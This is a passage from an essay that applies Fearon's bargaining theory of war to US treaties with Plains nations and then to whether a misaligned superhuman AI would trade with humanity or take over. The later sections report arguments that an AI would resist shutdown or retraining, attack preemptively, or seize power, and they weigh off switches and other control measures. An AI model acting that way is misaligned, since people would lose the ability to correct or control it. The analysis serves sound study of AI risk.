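In the cheap war, with *p* at 0.99 and *c* at 0.02, the weak side keeps half the land only if *w* is at least 0.47. How much concern that requires depends on how much harm the war would do. If the harm to the weak side equals the value of the disputed land, the strong side must care about the other's losses nearly half as much as its own. If the harm is ten times the value of the land, it must care only about a twentieth as much. Even slight concern can therefore protect people when a war would kill many of them over land of little value, but it protects them much less when the strong side can win by burning lodges and shooting horses, with few deaths in battle.

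One clear advantage of concern over cost is that railways and telegraphs do not reduce it. After the Plains nations lost their power to fight, eastern opinion turned further against killing them, so *w* probably rose while *c* fell. Yet the Plains nations went on losing land, partly because Congress had alternatives to a deal besides war, which the formula leaves out. It could stop the rations, or take the land by law without the required signatures. Neither measure required shooting anyone, so people who objected to massacres might object to these measures less. The weak side's share depends on the cheapest method the strong side is willing to use to get the land. Concern can therefore preserve a bargain over land only if it extends to what people lose without being attacked.

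### Promises by a side that is growing stronger

Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, which is that a side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain. Suppose the two sides sign a treaty while war is costly, and it lets the weak side keep half of what is in dispute forever. Later, war becomes cheap. The strong side would now rather fight than leave the other more than 3 per cent, so it demands new terms, and the weak side has to accept them. If both sides foresee this when they sign, any promise above 3 per cent for the later period is worthless.

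Suppose a treaty promises the weak side half of what is in dispute for ever, but its share falls to 3 per cent after ten years. With interest at 5 per cent, the treaty is worth only about 21 per cent of the total. Fighting at once, with one chance in five of winning, is worth 20 per cent minus the weak side's losses in the war, so signing is still slightly better. If the share falls after three years instead, the treaty is worth only about 16 per cent, even if the strong side gives up everything until then. The weak side should then fight at once unless it expects its losses to exceed 4 per cent of what is in dispute.

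In a war of this kind, Fearon explains, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect anyone to attack it. That fear may be justified even if neither side misjudges the other's strength or intentions. Francis Walker recognised the same incentive in 1873, and his policy of waiting three years for the railways depended on the Plains nations not making the calculation above.

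Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the change in strength has to be. Let fighting destroy a fraction *d* of what is in dispute, and let the rising side's chance of winning be about to increase by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side is sure to prefer war now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

An increase from 0.80 to 0.99 makes Δ equal to 0.19, so the condition holds if war would destroy less than about 16 per cent of what is in dispute. The increase also has to be sudden, because when strength changes slowly, the rising side can make up for each small change with a concession before the next one comes. Wars on the Plains threatened families, horses and winter food, and those losses would probably have been far above 16 per cent of the value of the land. That may be why so few nations fought for this reason alone, even when their leaders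 expected the government to break its word. Gall attended the council in 1868 even though he told the commissioners that they would not hold to a peace.

Land makes the problem worse because it is also a source of strength. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A wagon road through the Powder River country was a similarly small demand, but it brought forts, which could bring settlers. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which one side gives up territory a little at a time. If each loss weakens that side only slightly, it never has a reason to fight, since each new demand leaves it no worse off than a war would. War can occur in the model when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance abruptly. Many Native nations lost their land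 gradually, through a series of treaties, much as in the case where each loss is slight.

Federal officials also could not always control their own citizens. In the 1780s General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to Native nations, but more kept coming, as *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts. In California, federal commissioners made eighteen treaties in 1851 that would have reserved about 8.5 million acres. The Senate rejected them all. California senator John Weller explained that when miners wanted the gold on the reservations, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders." The government might have failed to keep those treaties even if it had sincerely meant to.

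Fearon suggests that a rising side can sometimes avoid a war by giving up part of its new strength, as the government did when it removed the Powder River forts. Red Cloud was wise to wait until the soldiers left before he signed. The rule that three-quarters of the men must sign any later sale of land was a weaker protection, because Congress could ignore it once the Lakota could no longer punish it for doing so. The seizure of the Black Hills was an example of this commitment problem. Walker's plan to put what the government owed into trust funds was an attempt to solve it, since money already in a fund does not depend on next year's Congress, though the government would have been the trustee.

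Powell adds another reason for war, which requires no change in strength. Keeping the peace also costs money, and a state may prefer one war to paying for defence indefinitely. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one side will want to fight if a war would destroy less than the two sides together spend each year on staying armed, provided that both care enough about the distant future. The comparison has the same form as the break-even calculation for rations in the 1870s. A government that spends more on an uneasy peace can save more by ending the threat, which explains why the expense of guarding the Plains could lead Taylor to ask for peace and Sherman to ask for the removal of the people he was guarding against.

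### Six hundred agreements, from mild to harsh

If strength determines what the weak side gets, the terms of American treaties should have worsened for Native nations as the United States grew stronger. The political scientist Arthur Spirling tested this in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012). He collected almost 600 documents from 1784 to 1911, including treaties that the Senate rejected and agreements made after 1871, and used a computer to measure how similar their wording was. The documents differed mainly in one respect, which he interpreted as how harsh they were in the land and resources they required Native nations to give up. He checked this interpretation against the words in the documents, then traced how average harshness changed over time.

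Spirling found that the terms of US agreements with Indian nations began to grow harsher in the 1820s, when the United States was becoming much stronger than those nations. The terms changed little in 1871, which historians had often treated as the turning point because the president then lost the power to make treaties with Indian nations and the House of Representatives gained a say. In his own summary of the work, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), Spirling concludes that against overwhelming power "specific institutional arrangements make little difference" to what the weaker party gets.

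The date counts against the view that the standing army caused the change. If the army had been the main cause, terms should have hardened in the 1840s or after 1865, depending on when that army is taken to have begun. The date fits Fearon's model better, as does the fact that battles became common only after the terms had worsened. In that model, the stronger side demands more as its chance of victory rises, whether or not any fighting follows.

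Wording is an imperfect measure of terms, however. In *Digitally Analyzing the Uneven Ground*, Catalano (2018) traced repeated passages through nearly four hundred treaties and found that treaty writers often copied both language and content from earlier ones. Two treaties can therefore look alike because a clerk copied from one when writing the other. The treaties of 1867–68 promised the Kiowa, Cheyenne and Lakota the same clothing in much the same words, but gave the Lakota about six times as much per person for other goods as the Kiowa and Comanche. Comparing whole documents could easily miss this difference, though it was the part of the treaties that best reflected how much each nation could make a war cost.

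The average also hides such exceptions. Terms across the country had been getting harsher for forty years when the Lakota won the removal of three forts, because the cost of a war depended on where it would take place and whom the Army would have to fight. Spirling's conclusion about institutions is also broader than his test, which examined a change in who negotiated for the United States. That change is poor evidence of what a court willing to enforce the treaties might have achieved, since in *Lone Wolf* the Supreme Court left Congress free to break them.

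## Would the cost of conflict restrain a capable AI?

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence also use Fearon's model. AI companies are trying to build systems that can make and carry out long plans, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that such systems pursue only the goals people want. Researchers call an AI misaligned if its goals conflict with those of the people around it. If a misaligned AI could win a fight with humanity, it might simply take the land, power stations and computers it could use. Or it might bargain, because it would lose more by fighting than by making a deal. This would be cost-based restraint again, with humanity as the weaker side.

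### Who compares AI with colonists

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, uses the Native American comparison to answer people who expect trade to protect humanity. They rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the principle never guaranteed that Europeans would do best by dealing peacefully with the peoples of the Americas and letting them keep their territory: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

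The Plains record supports Yudkowsky on this point. The United States wanted roads, farms and gold from the Lakota and the Kiowa, and had much less use for their work. But *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that he blames the wrong theory. In the original model of comparative advantage, a party that dislikes the terms can refuse them and support itself. If refusing means death, the model does not apply. By that standard, the Lakota could trade freely only until they could no longer live on buffalo and depended on the agency for beef.

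Other writers use the colonial comparison for different purposes. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* likens humanity to the Aztecs and the Māori just before Europeans arrived, and quotes a similar passage from a 2024 work by Henry Kissinger and others. An essay from the Stanford Humanities Center takes up Professor Rangi Matamua's question of whether AI is a new coloniser of Indigenous peoples. Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) compares today's AI race with the competition among colonial states and companies in the seventeenth century. In that comparison, the danger comes from the people who own AI, and the AI has no goals of its own.

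### The case for bargaining

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, gives the fullest version of the hopeful argument. Its premises are that attacking humanity would be costly and might fail, that trading with people would benefit an AI more in the long run, and that each side could rely on the other's promises. If all three hold, even an AI that cared nothing for people would choose to trade with them.

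Salib and Goldstein think present law makes the last premise false. A company owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it if its goals turn out wrong. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and the company has reason to act before it can. They illustrate this with invented payoffs. If both sides hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking yields more whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had held back.

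Salib and Goldstein argue that a law against switching AIs off would not solve this. It would benefit AIs only by making people worse off, so AIs would expect people to repeal it when it became inconvenient. A peace treaty would not work either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the breach. They would instead let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court could enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides would gain from it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized.

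This calculation leaves out interest. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only at low rates. By the same formula as for rations that never end, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3 ÷ *r* today, where *r* is the interest rate per trade. This exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06 per cent. If trades are daily, that limit is equivalent to a yearly rate of about 24 per cent, so trade is clearly the better choice. If there is only one trade a year, attack is better at almost any ordinary rate. The numbers are only illustrations, but the argument needs trade to be frequent or very valuable.

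The model also assumes that the winner of a war gets 5,000 and then stops earning. An AI that captured power stations and factories could run them, and might get richer faster than by trading. Peace is therefore safer in the model than it would be if the victor could replace the people it defeated.

Even with contract rights, mutual attack remains a stable outcome in the model, because neither side wants to be the only one holding back. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself signal that people intend to trade. Barnett (2024) makes a similar proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects AIs with legal freedoms to have less reason to deceive people, because they could pursue their goals openly. He had earlier written that the first version of Salib and Goldstein's article matched many of his own thoughts.

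### What people would have to sell

People could at first sell resources to the AI, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would end once the AI had them. After that, human work would have to be worth buying. Salib and Goldstein explain how it could be, even if AIs did every job better. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. In the same way, an AI might pay people to look after its computers so that it could use its own capacity for something more valuable.

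A lawyer has only so many hours, but an AI can copy itself, so its limit is more likely to be computer chips or energy. The argument depends on which. If chips are scarce, an AI saves them by hiring people, who do not need advanced chips to live and can be paid in things the AI has plenty of. But people need energy, and if that is scarce, Salib and Goldstein write, the AI's incentive would be to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

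The Plains nations were in a position much like the second. They and the settlers needed the same grass, timber and river valleys, so the settlers gained by removing the nations. A people who lived on something the settlers did not want would have been cheaper to leave alone.

Trade may not protect anyone, even where it is profitable. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that an AI would trade with people who already had some way to protect themselves, but that the prospect of trade would not make them any safer. An AI that could take everything would compare what people produced with what it could produce from the same resources. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade is associated with peace. Their evidence includes lower levels of religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded, though neither community there could replace the other with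 machines.

### When fighting becomes cheap

War between countries is expensive now partly because people are the most valuable thing in an economy, and war kills them. *AGI and war* makes this point in reply to the economist Garett Jones, who argued that powerful countries' restraint towards weak ones today is evidence that a very powerful AI would be restrained too. If machines did most of the work, killing people would destroy much less of what an attacker wanted. An AI with its own robots, factories and copies could also keep producing without the people it was fighting.

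Salib and Goldstein concede that the cost of conflict would not restrain an AI of unlimited power. Such an AI could make deadly weapons at trivial cost, use them before people could respond, and leave the world's resources undamaged. They argue that only an extremely powerful AI could do all of this. But the restraint would weaken well before an AI became that powerful. By Fearon's reasoning, the share that people could keep would shrink towards nothing as the AI became surer of winning and war became less destructive.

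Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than people because bargaining models do not apply to someone stepping on an anthill. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks the usual lesson from ants is broadly wrong. The common explanation for why humans do not trade with ants is that humans can take whatever ants have, but humans also have no way to make an ant an offer. People and AIs already share languages. The Lakota and the United States could also negotiate, through interpreters, and the United States still took the Black Hills.

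Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares take the bleakest view. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviewed in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, argues that AI smarter than humans at everything would end life on Earth. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, their reason is that people have no reliable way to make an AI's goals match their own. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily, in many different ways. If takeover isn't that easy, an AI has to weigh the chance of failure, and the choice of whether to attempt it becomes much less obvious.

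Both views can be right about different stages. While an AI depends on people to make its chips and run its power stations, attacking them would be reckless. The disagreement is about how long that stage would last and whether the bargains made during it would hold once it ended.

Trade itself might shorten the period in which the cost of conflict restrains an AI. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to attack with few losses, and that people would then have lost their earlier chance of winning. They still think that granting rights would lower the overall risk, because in their model an AI of moderate power without rights attacks almost at once. Their conclusion depends heavily on that claim. If such an AI would usually wait, or if people could usually contain it, giving it property might make a manageable danger unmanageable.

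Salib and Goldstein propose legal duties to stop this from happening. The law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and set penalties according to how much a breach would help an AI escape control. People could also keep an attack dangerous for an AI. Even an off switch with only a fair chance of working would make an attack riskier. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people.

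The Lakota could make the Powder River road useless, but that threat worked only until the government found other routes and cheaper ways to fight. Likewise, the threat of losing its chip factories would restrain an AI less if it could guard or rebuild them.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Yudkowsky disputes the argument that a powerful AI might spare humanity, even if humanity had nothing to sell, because doing so would take almost none of the AI's resources. By his calculation, an AI that surrounded the Sun with machinery to collect its energy would give up about one part in two billion of the total by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. For Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, with $170 billion, the same share would be about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford it. Whether he would spend it depends almost entirely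 on the condition "if he wanted to".

A reader replied that Arnault had given away about $100 million. That shows that rich people give, but Arnault chose where the money went. For the claim about slight concern to hold, then, an AI needs more than some generosity. It has to care about the people alive now, in a way they would welcome.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* summarises the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that an AI may well be at least somewhat nice to humans, much as humans are somewhat nice to animals. Soares disagrees, and in *But why would the AI kill us?* he asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" at its rear, since people who survived might build a rival to it. One reply to his post put the chance that a takeover would kill billions closer to 50 per cent than 99 per cent.

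In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt says a takeover by misaligned AIs would probably kill a large fraction of humanity but is unlikely to cause literal extinction. He adds that people should probably act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill a quarter of humanity or nine-tenths.

Soares's question matters here because an AI's decision to keep people alive would depend on more than the resources required. An AI might care slightly about people and still kill them because it feared them, or because they were in the way during a war with someone else. Similarly, the Army cut off the Northern Cheyenne's food at Fort Robinson to make them go south, not to save money.

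An AI's slight concern for people also has to outweigh whatever else it could do with the same resources. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI willing to pay a dollar for each person's survival. If it were taking Earth apart for materials, a dollar would no longer buy the air and food a person needs. Slight concern can fail even when keeping people alive costs little, as it did for the Piegan in 1883. Nobody with the power to pay for their food cared enough to make sure it arrived.

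### Alive, but on what terms?

Keeping people alive takes far fewer resources than leaving them what they have. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs only about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI with slight concern for people could therefore feed them without leaving them the planet. The United States made a similar choice when it issued beef to Native Americans and took their land. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that preserving people as computer simulations would be even more efficient than feeding them.

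People could lose wealth and power without being miserable. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that the word "disempowerment" covers a world in which people receive less than 1 per cent of all income but live very well. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, 1 per cent of it would be ten times the size of today's entire economy. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which humanity loses most of its relative wealth and authority without violence, and people keep their legal rights.

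But a small share of a large economy is secure only if whoever controls the rest keeps paying it. Congress cut the Sioux rations even as the United States was growing richer. Barnett's outcome requires either that people own something AIs cannot take by changing the law, or that AIs do not want to take what people own.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that property rights could survive a very large difference in ability. One asked how a society could respect the property of dogs, who could not tell when someone was cheating them. The reader thought people might quickly lose everything in trades they did not understand, and suggested an income for everyone to make the losses less permanent. People living on such an income might be comfortable, but they would depend on whoever issued it, as the Lakota did.

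### Where the comparison breaks down

Humanity starts from a much stronger position than the Plains nations did. In 1867 the Lakota faced a country of tens of millions of people, whose growth they could not prevent. People build AI systems, own the computers they run on and can still decide how fast to improve them. For now, people also decide whether bargaining costs less than fighting. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* advises developers to grant an AI's unintended wishes when doing so is safe and costs little, because refusing would needlessly turn cooperation into conflict. Goldstein even suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that each side would have a clear border to respect. This would resemble a reservation, except that it would be for the side expected to grow stronger.

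People's head start over AI is useful only if they act together. Goldstein recommends a cap on improvements in AI, but a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose business. Its owners would gain from a more capable system, while everyone would share the danger. Anderson and McChesney found the same division between settlers who wanted land and taxpayers who paid for the wars. Goldstein's analysis deliberately leaves out competing interests within each side, so it may understate how hard it would be for people to agree to slow down.

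Institutions are harder to judge. Salib and Goldstein note that courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and non-citizens who cannot vote, and that governments seldom tax them into ruin, because doing so would end a profitable trade. If AIs came to hold most of the power, people would have to rely on AIs reasoning the same way. The Kiowa are a warning, since they could sue in federal court and still lost their land in *Lone Wolf*. American property law worked well for settlers throughout these years, but reliable contracts among the powerful did not lead them to keep their promises to weaker groups.

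AIs might be less free to break their word if many of them, with different goals, relied on the same courts and currencies as people. If one AI seized human property, the others could then worry about their own. But the AIs could also agree on rules that protected AIs and excluded people, as settlers and their government excluded Native nations.

Humanity's biggest advantage, compared with the Plains nations, is that people can shape the values of the side they fear. The Plains nations had almost no say in how Americans raised their children, and by the 1880s Americans were deciding how Plains children should be raised. AI companies, by contrast, train the systems that might one day overpower them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AIs to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let people make credible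 contracts with them.

Aversion to risk would make an AI accept less. An AI indifferent to risk would want at least half of everything to give up an even chance of winning it all. An AI whose satisfaction rose with the square root of what it had would accept a quarter, but if it had a 99 per cent chance of winning, it would still want about 98 per cent. Like the cost of war, aversion to risk protects people mainly while the outcome is in doubt. Concern for people would protect them even when the AI was sure to win, but Yudkowsky denies that anyone can now train a superhuman AI to have that concern, and Salib and Goldstein agree that nobody knows how to give AIs the intended goals reliably.

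The costs of conflict could also fall much faster than they did on the Plains. The Army needed about ten years after 1867 to end most Lakota resistance, and everyone could see the railways, towns and hide hunters that helped it. Goldstein expects AI to improve in sudden jumps, and perhaps to speed up its own development. In Powell's model, such jumps are the most dangerous kind of change. People might be tempted to attack an AI before it grew stronger, and an AI that expected this might attack first.

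Physical limits could slow the change. Software can copy itself in moments, but power stations, mines and chip factories take years to build, and an AI that needed people to run them would have reason to keep the peace. This restraint would weaken as people handed that work to machines, which they might do willingly because it was cheaper. People could at the same time come to depend on AIs for food, if AIs took over farms and the food supply, much as commercial hunting left the Plains nations dependent on rations.

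It would also be hard to tell when the balance had shifted. Goldstein points out that tests of AI ability do not measure how likely an AI is to win a war, and that people and AIs have never fought one that either could learn from. Commissioner Smith misjudged Sitting Bull's strength even after years of dealing with the Sioux. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people will know when the first AI able to threaten them is about to arrive, and they would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late. Red Cloud could test the government's good faith more easily, because he could wait until the soldiers had left before he signed.
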